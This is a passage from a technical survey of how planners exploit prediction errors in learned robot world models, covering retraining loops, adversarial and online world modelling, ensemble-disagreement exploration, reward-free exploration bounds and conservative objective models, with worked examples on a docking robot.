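In a second test with 24 candidate sequences, using the simulator's predictions instead of LeWM's improved progress by similar amounts across the groups, with gains of 0.44 from high-risk starts, 0.47 from medium-risk starts and 0.33 from randomly chosen ones. The controller that used LeWM did worst from the high-risk starts, at −0.10 compared with about 0.05 from the others. Each group contains only four starts, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Still, the search for large errors didn't clearly identify the starts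 where better predictions would help most, which fits the earlier finding in *Not All Errors Matter* that total prediction error is a poor guide to planning success.

These controllers chose among very few sequences, all from an ordinary policy. A planner that refines thousands of candidates could lose much more to model exploitation, and those losses might occur from different starting points.

### An experiment that would compare the two directly

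No published study appears to run both a planner and a search for errors in the same world model and compare the regions they reach. Research on deliberate attacks doesn't provide this comparison. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, look for tiny changes to a camera image that make a world model start from the wrong state or confuse one action with another. These attacks corrupt the model's input, whereas a planner exploits wrong predictions that the model makes from accurate input.

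The nearest thing to a comparison comes from two separate studies of DINO-WM on Wall. Among 900 selected layouts, Shi and colleagues found 92 in which the agent went through the opening but the model predicted that it would stay on its original side. Such an error makes a good plan look bad, so an on-policy check would miss it. Tian and colleagues' planner had the opposite problem, choosing plans that looked good but didn't work.

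Both results could come from the faulty positions in Wall's training data. Because the model predicts too little movement, the predicted agent might stop short of an opening that the real agent passes through, and the planner's oversized actions carry the real agent too far. Neither study tested this explanation, and they may have used different versions of the model. If this explanation is right, the two searches found the same fault through different plans, and counting the plans they share would not reveal the connection.

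A direct comparison could use Wall, where the simulator can restart exactly and researchers already know the main fault:

1. Run CEM from the same starts, with the same proposal distribution and 9,000 candidates per search, and change only the score. One version minimises the predicted cost. Another maximises the gap between predicted and true cost in either direction. A third counts only the errors that make a plan look too good, which would show how much of the difference comes from underrated plans.

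2. Execute the plans that each version selects, and use the one-step errors from the telescoping lemma to find the state and action that contributed most to each gap. Two plans then count as having the same error if they go wrong in nearly the same place, even if the rest of their routes differ.

3. Measure the overlap in both directions. The error-hunter might find nearly all of the planner's errors along with many others, in which case the planner would find only a small share of the error-hunter's.

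4. Run the planner again with new random seeds, and measure its overlap with itself. If two runs of the same planner share only 60% of their errors, an overlap of 55% with the error-hunter says little about the effect of the goal.

5. Replace the model's predictions with the simulator's wherever one search found errors, and run the planner again. Do the same for the other search. The number of additional successes shows which errors were affecting the planner's choices.

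On the 148 Wall problems, each error-hunting version would need about 1.3 million simulated runs, which is practical for a dot moving through a doorway but impossible for a physical robot. The experiment should therefore also include a version that gives both searches the same small number of trials, such as 64. The planner would use its trials only to test its final plans, while the error-hunter would need them to guide its search. An error-hunter that finds all of the planner's errors with unlimited trials might miss most of them with 64.

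Researchers should also repeat the comparison after different numbers of rounds. If the overlap grows in the late rounds, when the remaining plans have nearly equal true costs, that would support the theoretical explanation of why the two searches differ. If the overlap stays low, testers would have good reason to run both searches.

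## Does retraining on the errors the planner finds remove them?

A failed trial is also training data, because it records what really happens where the model's prediction was wrong. The natural repair is a loop:

1. Run the planner in the current world model.
2. Carry out its plans in the reference and record the states they really reach.
3. Add the recordings to the training data.
4. Retrain the model on all the data and run the planner again.

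Suppose a thorough search sends the docking robot across the wall at 3.39 metres, just inside the gap that its model predicts, and the robot hits the door frame. Retraining will probably correct the prediction for 3.39, but the next plan depends on the model's new predictions for nearby crossing points. If the predicted edge moves by only 5 centimetres, the planner will choose a point just inside the new edge and the robot will hit the frame again. At that rate, the predicted edge takes eight rounds to move from 3.4 to 3.0 metres, though one round is enough if the model generalises better.

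Retraining could also move the predicted edge too far, to 2.8. The robot would then cross at 2.79 and dock after 22.1 seconds, as predicted. Crossing at 2.99 would cut this to 20.1 seconds, but the planner never tries it, so the loop never collects the data that would correct the mistake. On its own, the loop removes overestimates but not underestimates.

After retraining corrects one overestimate, the planner may also just choose another overrated plan. If the model rates 20 bad plans above the best plan that works, and each round corrects one of them, the robot fails for 20 rounds and succeeds in the 21st. The success rate can therefore stay flat while the model improves. Retraining a neural network changes many predictions at once, so it can also create new overestimates. The Go program KataGo learned to resist the ring attacks it had trained against and then lost to new variations.

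### What the loop guarantees

Control engineers used this loop long before anyone proved much about it. They fitted a model, tested the resulting controller, and collected more data where it did badly. In 2005, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved that a version starting from an expert's demonstrations finds a policy as good as the expert's. Their proof covers certain kinds of system and assumes that the true dynamics are among the models that training can produce. Ross and Bagnell dropped that second assumption, which will rarely hold for a model trained on camera images.

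In each round, they collect half the data from the planner's runs and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as a person's driving. They stop each planner run with probability 1 − γ at every step and keep only the last transition, which gives early states more weight, as in the telescoping lemma. They then refit the model to all the data collected so far.

The guarantee compares the planner with any other policy. In a single round,

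loss ≤ shortfall + (H/2) × (error on the planner's states + error on the other policy's states)

The shortfall is the planner's shortfall inside the model, as before, and H is γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of possible costs. The planner's half of the data measures the first error directly. The second error is at most c times the error on the exploration data, where c is the largest mismatch ratio between that policy and those data (c₂ in the earlier bound). Since c is at least 1, averaging over rounds gives

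average loss ≤ average shortfall + c × H × average error on the new data

Some of the data in each round come from running the planner with the current model, so the measured error includes errors in any unfamiliar states the planner reaches. The planner can still find new errors in any one round, but the data accumulate, and a good learner can't keep predicting them badly. The learner must have "no regret", meaning that its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

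Without the exploration half, the robot that crosses at 2.79 would keep confirming its own predictions and never learn that the doorway is wider.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It is loose. With γ at 0.9, costs between 0 and 1, c at 5 and an average error of 0.01, it allows a loss of 4.5 when the largest possible total cost is 10.
- It needs a learner with no regret. The standard proof that refitting to all past data achieves this assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.
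- It needs a nearly optimal planner, as Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, points out. Otherwise the shortfall may be large.
- It covers the average round, not the last one. If nine rounds each lose 1 and the tenth loses 11, the average loss is only 2.

At least one round's planner must do as well as the average, but the bound doesn't show which one. A team could test the planner from every round and deploy the best, but its test score would overestimate its performance on average because of the optimizer's curse, so the team would need to test it again on new problems.

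Formal verification has an older loop of this kind, black-box checking, which Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1999. A program learns a finite-state model of a system by experimenting on it, then searches the model for violations of a stated property. If it finds one, it tries the same steps on the real system, and either confirms the violation or uses the mismatch to correct the model. If the search finds no violation, the program tests the system for any other difference from the model. If there is a known limit on the system's number of states, the loop eventually gives a definite answer, but the number of tests can grow exponentially with the gap between that limit and the size of the learned model. A robot that plans from camera images has no such limit, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

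### Errors that more data can't remove

Suppose the robot's model uses a single speed for every floor. A tiled hallway is 24 metres long, and the robot drives it at 1.2 metres per second, which takes 20 seconds. A carpeted shortcut is 20 metres long, but the robot drives it at only 0.8 metres per second, which takes 25 seconds. The model predicts that the shorter route is faster whatever speed it learns, so the planner always takes the carpet. If all the new data come from the robot's own trips, the model soon predicts 25 seconds correctly, and the planner passes an on-policy check while losing five seconds on every trip. Adding data from the hallway changes the estimated speed but not the planner's choice of route. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but it is weak here because no model with a single speed is accurate on both floors.

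A limited model can still be useful if its mistakes don't build up. Talvitie describes a simple shooting game in which small bullseyes move back and forth across the targets. The model predicts from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. When it gets a bullseye wrong, the predicted image is unlike anything in the training data, and the next prediction is worse. Within a few steps whole targets disappear, even though this model has the lowest one-step error possible.

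Talvitie's remedy runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the true next state from its own flawed prediction of the current one. The trained model still misplaces the bullseyes but keeps the targets on the screen. Talvitie proves that the error measured this way bounds the error in predicted value more tightly than ordinary one-step error does, provided the game has no randomness and the actions in the rollouts don't depend on the state. In a game with randomness, the method can penalise a perfect model. For example, if a real coin lands heads and the model's simulated coin lands tails, the model correctly predicts that its own coin will stay tails, but training counts this as an error because the real coin still shows heads.

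### Online and adversarial world modelling

Agrawal and colleagues tested the repair loop on DINO-WM in a paper first posted in December 2025. They wanted to improve gradient-based planning, which did worse than CEM with this model. They call their version of the loop online world modelling:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and use its first and last states as the start and goal.
2. Run the gradient-based planner between them in the world model.
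3. Carry out the planned actions in the simulator and encode the states they really reach.
4. Add this corrected trajectory to the training data, train the model on next-state prediction, and repeat.

They ran this on 6,000 trajectories for Push-T, 500 for PointMaze and 1,920 for Wall. It needs a simulator or some other reference during training, so they also tried a method that needs none, adversarial world modelling:

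1. Take recorded transitions, each consisting of a latent state z, an action a and the next latent state z′.
2. Add small random changes to z and a, within limits based on how much the recorded values vary.
3. Compute how the prediction error depends on each number in z and a. Take one step in the direction that raises the error, then clip the changes to the limits.
4. Train the model to predict the original z′ from the changed inputs.

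In symbols, training looks for the model f that minimises

the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ_z and δ_a. The single step in item 3 approximates this maximum and doubles the number of gradient computations in training.

The table gives success rates on 50 problems per task. Each planner planned five blocks of actions, executed the first, and then planned again, up to ten times.

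| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online modelling | After adversarial modelling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Retraining on the planner's own corrected plans helped only on PointMaze. Adversarial training helped on every task and let the gradient planner match or beat CEM in about a tenth of the planning time. It also helped LeWM, though by less, from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

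With only 50 problems per task, the two unchanged scores are weak evidence that online modelling had no effect. If the runs before and after retraining were independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 16 points either way, so online modelling could have moderately helped or hurt. The retraining loop may also have been too short, since success can stay flat until retraining removes the last overestimate that matters.

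Another difference from Ross and Bagnell's method may matter. According to the text, the corrected trajectories are added to the data the model already trains on, but the pseudocode starts a new dataset containing only those trajectories. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they left out the exploration data, which makes up half of the training data in Ross and Bagnell's method.

### Smoothness or coverage?

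Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradient-based planning fails mainly because the predicted cost, as a function of the actions, has many local minima where the search gets stuck. Adversarial training smooths this function, while online modelling widens the range of states the model has seen but doesn't smooth the function. They conclude that more data and computing alone will not make gradient-based planning viable.

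The results on Push-T suggest that wrong predictions weren't the main problem. CEM solved 92% of the problems with the original model, so the model was already accurate enough for CEM to find good plans that the gradient search missed. Jia and colleagues likewise found that most of CEM's failures with DINO-WM on Push-T occurred because the search missed a solution. If wrong predictions weren't the main problem, retraining on corrected plans shouldn't help much. Adversarial training also used no new trials, so its gains can't come from new facts about the world.

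PointMaze is harder to explain this way. Online modelling raised success there by 20 points, two-thirds as much as adversarial training did. Yet Agrawal and colleagues report that it didn't reduce the gap between the predicted and true costs of the final plans on the same task. Replanning may explain this, because a robot that plans ten times can reach the goal even if each plan's predicted cost is too low. Either way, coverage seems to have helped on this task.

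The direct evidence about smoothness is a set of plots for Push-T. Agrawal and colleagues computed the cost of 2,500 plans on a grid, in a flat slice that contains the expert's plan and the plans found before and after retraining. The adversarially trained model has a broader basin around the expert's plan, while the model retrained with online modelling looks much like the original. One slice per model can't show how rugged the rest of the landscape is. Smoother landscapes also came with smaller gaps between predicted and true cost, so either could have raised the success rate.

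Running CEM on the adversarially trained model would help separate the two explanations. CEM doesn't follow gradients, so if its scores also improved, the model had probably become better at ranking plans. For the simulated tasks, the results table gives CEM's scores only with the original model.

Another check on Wall casts doubt on whether the perturbations themselves caused the gain. Agrawal and colleagues varied how far the method could change the latent state and the action, and saw no consistent effect on success until the changes to the latent state became large. The range they describe as stable includes zero for both, and at zero the method is just further training on the original recordings. Taken literally, this means some or all of the gain on Wall came from the extra training. A comparison with the same amount of ordinary training would settle this.

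### Worst-case inputs with their old answers

Adversarial world modelling searches for changes to an input that give a large error, but the errors it finds may not be real. It measures them against the outcome of the original input, because nobody carries out the changed one. Suppose the robot drove 0.50 metres on a command of 0.50. Training changes the command to 0.52 but keeps 0.50 metres as the right answer. A perfect model would predict 0.52 metres and be penalised for a 2-centimetre error.

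Its success therefore doesn't show that the search found any real errors. The search finds inputs where a small change alters the prediction a lot, and training makes the model less sensitive to such changes. Stronger searches didn't consistently help. With one, two and three search steps, the success rate was 94%, 96% and 94% on PointMaze, and 94%, 90% and 94% on Wall.

Reduced sensitivity is harmful where a small change in the robot's position actually changes the outcome. Suppose a recording shows the robot passing through the doorway at 2.98 metres. A change of 5 centimetres puts it at 3.03, inside the door frame, but the training target is still a successful pass. The method would then strengthen the error that sends the robot into the frame. Agrawal and colleagues found that large changes to the latent state can sharply reduce success, and suggest that such changes alter what the state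 means.

### What the faulty labels on Wall do to the comparison

Wall's training data contains faulty positions, which Agrawal and colleagues don't mention. This fault should have made Wall an ideal case for the repair loop, because the simulator's outcomes differ from the model's predictions on nearly every plan. Correcting the positions more than doubled CEM's success in Tian and colleagues' tests, but online modelling left the gradient planner at 80%.

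There are several possible reasons. If the software that recorded the new runs stored positions in the same faulty way, retraining would have repeated the mistake. Any old recordings in the training data would also have reinforced it. Agrawal and colleagues let the planner replan up to ten times, which may have hidden the fault before retraining began, as replanning did for CEM. The result on Wall is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop can remove a true error.

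Adversarial training reached 96% on Wall using the same recordings, without correcting the fault. It changes the position input separately from the image features, so the model may have learned to rely less on the faulty positions. No experiment has tested that explanation. If it is right, the method made the model tolerate bad data on Wall, which is useful but differs from finding and correcting an error.

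### Updating the world model as the policy changes

Several recent robot systems use the loop to train a policy instead of planning at run time. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The world model generates video of what would happen if the robot took the policy's actions, another component checks whether the task succeeded, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards actions with good predicted results. This training can exploit errors in the world model much as a planner does.

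*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started from a world model trained mostly on successful recordings, which couldn't imitate failures well. They fine-tuned it on the policy's own runs, including failures, and then trained the policy inside it. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 real runs and to 57.6% with 1,280. The best method that learned from the same runs without a world model reached 37.3% and 42.4%. On a physical robot that had to fit a square block over a peg with 5 millimetres of clearance, success rose from 53% to 70% in 30 trials.

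These numbers show that training in an updated world model can work, but they don't isolate the effect of the update. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating it in *WoVR* by keeping the amount of data fixed. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of the original policy, improved the policy inside it, and then refined the model with 1,000 runs of the improved policy. For comparison, they trained another model on 2,500 runs of the original policy. The table gives the policy's average success on two groups of simulated tasks.

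| Data for the world model | Success |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 runs of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 runs of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand more runs of the old policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand runs of the new one added 6.7. This is the best evidence here that data from the current policy are more useful than other data, as Ross and Bagnell's analysis would suggest. But Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the policies in the comparison also had a second stage of training, which could explain part of the difference.

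Their training curves show the same divergence as CEM's long searches on Wall. Before the update, the success rate inside the world model could keep rising while real success lagged behind, but afterward the two were closer. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *WoVR+* that the new runs are added to the original ones, as in Ross and Bagnell's loop. Their extended system raised success on a four-stage phone-packing task from 30% to 75%, but it also redesigned the world model and the training method, so the gain can't all be attributed to the update.

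Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, went through two rounds of policy training on a physical robot, with 30 trials per task at each stage:

| Task | Original policy | After the first round | After updating the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Each round started again from the original policy, so the second gain doesn't come from training the same policy for longer. That gain is only four more successes per task, which could be due to chance, but the total gain, from 12 successes in 60 trials to 31, is much too large to be explained that way.

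The cube task also gives a physical example of a policy moving to a new error. The original policy pushed at imprecise angles. The first round of retraining reduced this problem, but the policy then began moving in front of the cube, because the world model predicted the results of that movement badly. Liu and colleagues added runs of this policy to the data, and the next policy pushed more precisely. They don't report how often each kind of failure occurred, so we can't tell from the success rates how many errors the update removed and how many new ones replaced them.

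Near misses were especially useful as training data. Without them, the world model showed the right outcome in 60% of simulated runs on one task, down from 92%, and in 66% on another, down from 90%. A model trained only on clean successes tends to show the robot grasping objects that it would narrowly miss in reality.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver-assistance system from comma.ai whose steering policy was trained inside a world model learned from recordings of human driving. The paper describes no step that uses the policy's failures to update the world model. In a separate simulator, the policy passed all 24 lane-keeping tests and 19 of 20 lane-change tests. A policy trained only to imitate recordings passed 5 of the lane-keeping tests and 8 of the lane-change tests, although it predicted recorded driving more accurately. According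 to a companion post with the same title (2025), comma.ai shipped the work in openpilot 0.10, and the system was active for 52% of the distance that 500 users drove over about two months. That figure measures how much people used the system and doesn't indicate how often it was wrong.

Goff and colleagues saw a policy exploit errors in an older simulator, which shifted recorded images to a new viewpoint. The shift left visual flaws that real camera images don't have. These flaws grew with the distance from the original path, so the policy could use them to work out which way to steer. The researchers added noise that limits the information passing from the images to the steering policy to about 700 bits, rather than correcting the simulator. The flaws remain in the images, but the policy is less able to use them.

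## Which search objectives extend the check beyond the planner's ordinary plans?

Retraining on a planner's failures mostly corrects the errors that the planner reaches. To find other errors, testers can keep the planner's search method and change the score. CEM only needs a score for each candidate plan, and that score can measure something other than progress towards the goal. For example, Shrinah and Eder added a safety violation to the planner's goal.

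The docking robot's four plans show what a search using each score would find. The model correctly predicts that plan A, the doorway, is worth 10. It overestimates plan B, the door frame (worth 2, predicted 12), and the planner picks that plan. It also overestimates plan D, the staircase (worth −50, predicted 5), and underestimates plan C, the side corridor (worth 9, predicted −20).

### Searching for overestimates

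The most direct objective is

maximise V̂(p) − V(p)

where the true value V(p) comes from a reference. This search ranks D first, with a gap of 55, and B second, with a gap of 10. It never looks for C, whose gap is −29. Agrawal and colleagues measure the same thing in terms of cost:

Δ = L_env − L_model

L_model is the predicted distance from the goal at the end of a plan, and L_env is the distance after the simulator runs the plan. Δ is used here to diagnose plans that an ordinary planner has already chosen, rather than to search for new ones.

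Testers can focus on errors that could change the planner's choice by considering only plans whose predicted value is within a margin m of the best prediction. The best prediction here is 12, so a margin of 5 includes A and B, and a margin of 7 also includes D. This filter needs no trials because it uses only predictions. The right margin depends on how much the building, the goals or the model may change after deployment.

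The main drawback is that every remaining candidate needs a trial. At two minutes per trial, a CEM search of 9,000 candidates would take 300 hours for a single start, whereas an on-policy check needs one trial. Searching for the value gap is therefore practical in a fast simulator, or with a method that learns from a few trials where to look next, like the one Shi and colleagues used for prediction errors.

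Testers who also want to find underrated plans can search for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The definition of ε-exploitability in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests a suitable objective:

maximise the smaller of V(p) − V(p′) and V̂(p′) − V̂(p)

The robot has three such pairs. The model ranks D above C (a score of 25), B above C (7) and B above A (2). This search finds the error about the corridor, but it gives the lowest score to the only pair that currently affects the robot. It also has to try C, although the model gives no reason to. Almost any imperfect model has some reversals, so testers need to decide in advance how small a reversal they will ignore.

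### Training a policy to find prediction errors

Instead of starting a new search for every problem, testers can train a policy that learns where the model tends to fail. Güzel and colleagues did this in Minecraft with the objective

maximise E[prediction error] − c × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the searching policy, π_ref is a fixed policy that plays much like people do, and c sets the penalty for straying from π_ref. The error score compares the predicted video with the real game and gives extra weight to motion and to errors that further training has not reduced.

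The penalty matters a great deal. The other searchers found 27 combinations of actions that appeared neither in the human recordings nor in the fixed policy's games. With c at 0.5, the setting that led to the camera-thrashing, the searching policy found none of them.

Güzel and colleagues also fine-tuned the world model on what the searcher found and, for comparison, fine-tuned it equally on the fixed policy's games. On three tasks that neither model had trained on, the error in predicted motion fell from 28.2 to 25.6 with the fixed policy's games and to 24.6 with the searcher's, so most of the improvement came from extra training rather than the search. The search helped more on the hardest tenth of the recordings, where the error was 31.6 with the fixed policy's games and 29.4 with the searcher's, and on the new combinations, where its advantage was 9.1%.

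Each configuration ran only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The experiments measured prediction error, not value, and didn't test whether a planner would do better with the improved model.

### Searching for disagreement

Measuring a prediction error takes a trial, but measuring disagreement among several models does not. Testers can train K models on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and score a state s and action a by the variance of their predictions:

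D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

μₖ is the prediction of model k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. The search then looks for the plan with the most disagreement along its route, and the robot carries out only that plan.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent called Plan2Explore around this score. It uses five small networks that predict the features of the next camera image, and it repeats three steps:

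1. Train the world model and the five networks on all the data so far.
2. Inside the world model, train a policy to reach states where the networks will disagree.
3. Run that policy in the real environment and add the recordings to the data.

The agent receives no reward during this phase. Afterwards, the researchers specify a task, and the agent learns a policy for it inside the world model without any further trials. Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated control tasks, where a perfect score is about 1,000. Dreamer, the agent they built Plan2Explore on, received rewards for each task throughout.

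| How the agent collected its data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 342 |
| Curiosity (seeks large prediction errors) | 489 |
| Plan2Explore (seeks disagreement) | 564 |
| Dreamer (seeks the task's reward) | 695 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average without knowing the tasks in advance, but its results varied widely. It beat Dreamer on a hopping task, 433 to 337, but did far worse on a four-legged walking task, 183 to 921. On four of the 20 tasks, random actions produced better data than Plan2Explore did. Plan2Explore came closer to Dreamer when it could practise each task briefly. On eight tasks, it scored 644 after a million steps without rewards and 150,000 steps with them. Dreamer scored 700 after 1.15 million steps, all with rewards.

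In an experiment more relevant to testing a planner, Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its data to learn to run backward and to flip in both directions. Dreamer did about as badly on these tasks as an agent with random data, while Plan2Explore did well on all of them. Data from one goal can therefore be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on another, even with the same body and physics.

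Much of Plan2Explore's success came from planning ahead. A version that used the same disagreement score but looked only one step beyond its existing data averaged 259 on the eight tasks, compared with 644 for the full method.

### Why models can agree on a mistake

Each model's prediction equals the truth plus an error that all the models share and an error of its own. Subtracting the average prediction cancels the shared error, so D measures only how much the models' own errors differ.

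Suppose the robot is about to drive into the door frame, which will stop it completely. Five models predict that it will move 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50 metres. They are all wrong by about half a metre, but the variance of their predictions is only 0.00005. In an unfamiliar room, they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 metres, and the robot moves 0.5. The average prediction is exactly right, but the variance is 0.1, 2,000 times as high. A disagreement search would choose the unfamiliar room and never test the door frame.

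Models can share an error because they learned from the same wrong labels, lack the same sensor or have the same design. More data of the same kind makes such models agree more closely on the wrong answer. But models often share errors only partly, which may be why penalising disagreement recovered about half of the lost success on Wall in tests by Tian and colleagues.

Disagreement between models has an advantage over prediction error when outcomes are random. No model can predict a lamp that flickers at random, so a search for prediction errors may keep returning to it. But models that have seen enough flickering all predict the average brightness, so their disagreement fades.

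Planners can also use disagreement as a penalty. The survey *World Models* (2026) contrasts Plan2Explore with MOPO, which subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from the predicted reward. A planner with this penalty favours plans on which the models agree, so any errors it still exploits are likely to be shared by the models. A disagreement search is therefore a poor test of such a planner, because it looks for errors the planner already avoids.

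More recent methods try to avoid using an ensemble. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several predictions from one stochastic model and adds their variance to the score that CEM uses to reach a goal. This requires training only one model, but because the predictions come from the same model, they may share more errors than an ensemble's would. Their variance can also reflect real randomness in the environment rather than gaps in what the model has learned.

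*Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) compares the predicted returns of alternative action sequences from the same state. Its score is the spread of those returns, scaled by how much the prediction varies when the model repeats the agent's own sequence. The method matched or beat the strongest competitor on 15 of 18 tasks. The score is high where the model predicts that the choice of action matters, so one confidently overrated plan could draw the search to a state. But if the model wrongly predicts that all the options are equally good, the score is low and doesn't direct the search there.

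### Planning for many goals

Testers can also keep the ordinary objective and change the goal. For every reward function r in some set, they run the planner to

maximise V̂ᵣ(p)

and carry out the plan it selects. A goal on the far side of the staircase might lead the robot's planner to D before anyone locks the doorway. A goal inside the side corridor is less likely to expose the error in C. The model predicts that every route into the corridor fails, so the planner may simply stop in front of the imagined obstruction.

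Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by learning how to reach each state through trials in the real environment. Their method applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions:

1. For each state and time step, set a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Use an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that earn this reward.
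2. Choose repeatedly at random among all these policies and record the runs.
3. Estimate the probability of each transition from the recordings.
4. When someone specifies a real task, plan for it in the estimated model.

With high probability, the resulting policy's value is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any number of reward functions, even if somebody chooses them after seeing the recordings.

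The guarantee depends on how well the recordings cover the environment, which has S states, A actions and H steps per episode. For any state that some policy can reach with more than a small probability, the recordings contain each action at least 1/(2SAH) as often as any policy would take it there. This limits the mismatch ratio in Ross and Bagnell's bound to 2SAH for every policy.

States that are harder to reach can't change the average value much, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a rare accident matters far more than an ordinary step, testers have to rescale the rewards, which requires a smaller ε and more exploration.

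The price of covering every reward is a factor of S. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the necessary number of episodes grows as

one known reward: SAH²/ε²

any reward: S²AH²/ε²

For a floor of 100 squares, with four moves, 20 steps and an ε of 1, these come to 160,000 and 16 million. The algorithm by Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues needs even more, because its main term grows with H⁵ instead of H². The factor of S arises because planning for any reward requires the probability of each of the S possible next states, while planning for one reward mainly requires the average value of the next state.

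Testers can avoid most of this sampling if they have a complete list of goals. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for N reward functions that needs a number of samples growing as H³SA × log(N)/ε². In a building with 200 rooms, moving from 200 destinations to all 39,800 pairs of start and destination would therefore only double the bound.

These guarantees don't carry over to a robot that plans from camera images, because the proofs rely on visiting the same states many times and the robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice. They can still hold in a large environment if it has a simple structure. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) assumes that transitions depend linearly on d known features, and its algorithm explores wherever its estimates are uncertain. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free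 Exploration* (2020), the amount of exploration needed in such a setting is of order d³H⁶/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) finds that, under this structure, learning without a reward is no harder than learning with one. A neural network trained on images doesn't come with such known features.

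Recent work on larger systems also aims to learn without rewards, but it doesn't provide the guarantee. For example, *InDRiVE* (2025) trains a driving model before anyone specifies a task and uses disagreement among small predictors to decide where to explore.

### Lowering predictions where the optimiser goes

All of these searches look for errors so that someone can correct them. Another approach makes the model pessimistic wherever the planner is likely to go, without checking whether its predictions there are wrong. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed it for design problems such as proteins and robot bodies, where testing each new design is expensive. Their model f̂ predicts the quality y of a design x, and training minimises

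½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α(E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)])

E_D is an average over the recorded designs, and E_μ is an average over the designs the optimiser reaches by starting from recorded ones and following the gradient of f̂ upwards for T steps. The first term fits f̂ to the recordings. The second, weighted by α, lowers predictions for the designs the optimiser reaches and raises them for the recorded designs.

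If the model could set every prediction separately and the optimiser's end points stayed fixed, the minimum would be

f̂(x) = y − α(μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

where μ(x)/D(x) is how often the optimiser reaches a design relative to how often it appears in the recordings. With α at 0.5, a design with a ratio of 5 gets a prediction 2 points too low. A recorded design that the optimiser never reaches gets one 0.5 points too high. The method therefore lowers predictions according to where the optimiser goes, including predictions that were already right.

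On seven design problems, the method's average normalised score was 0.985. Plain gradient search scored 0.750, and the best competitor, which ran its search on the average prediction of several models, scored 0.852. These scores count only the best of 128 proposed designs. A robot carries out one plan at a time, so it could do much worse than these scores suggest.

Trabucco and colleagues run 50 search steps both in training and in use, so that the optimiser stays where training has made the model pessimistic. They prove that, if α is large enough and several other assumptions hold, predictions for the designs the optimiser reaches within that many steps don't exceed the true values on average, though the model can still overrate individual designs.

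When Trabucco and colleagues varied the number of steps, the quality of the designs stayed fairly stable, more so than with plain gradient search. So although the guarantee depends on an exact match, good results didn't strictly require one, at least on the problems they tested. Matching the number of steps is still a sensible precaution, because training lowers predictions only at the end of each search, and a search of a different length may end somewhere else.

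For the docking robot, this training should lower the prediction for B until the planner prefers A, without any collisions during training. It does not help with C. It also leaves D overrated unless the search used in training reaches D, so the robot could still go down the stairs if the doorway is locked. Because the training also lowers correct predictions, it can make the planner overlook good plans that lie outside the recordings.

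The adversarial training that Agrawal and colleagues tested in 2025 is closely related, but it smooths the model instead of making it pessimistic. Trabucco and colleagues had already warned that smoothing may fail if the true outcomes change abruptly.

### Comparing forward and inverse predictions

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, argue that a model's uncertainty is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where testers need it most. They therefore compare the world model with two other sources of information. One is a generator trained on videos without action labels, which are much easier to collect than robot recordings. The other is an inverse model, which infers the action that led from one state to another. Their method works as follows:

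1. The generator proposes several plausible future states.
2. The inverse model infers an action that would lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts the result of each inferred action.
4. The robot executes the action whose predicted result is furthest from the proposed state, and both models train on what happens.

In symbols, the search picks the proposed state s̃ that maximises

d(s̃, f(s, h(s, s̃)))

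where s is the current state, h is the inverse model, f is the world model and d is a distance. The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues begins with the world model's prediction instead. Liu and colleagues put the world model last because a bad prediction could give the inverse model a state unlike anything in its training data.

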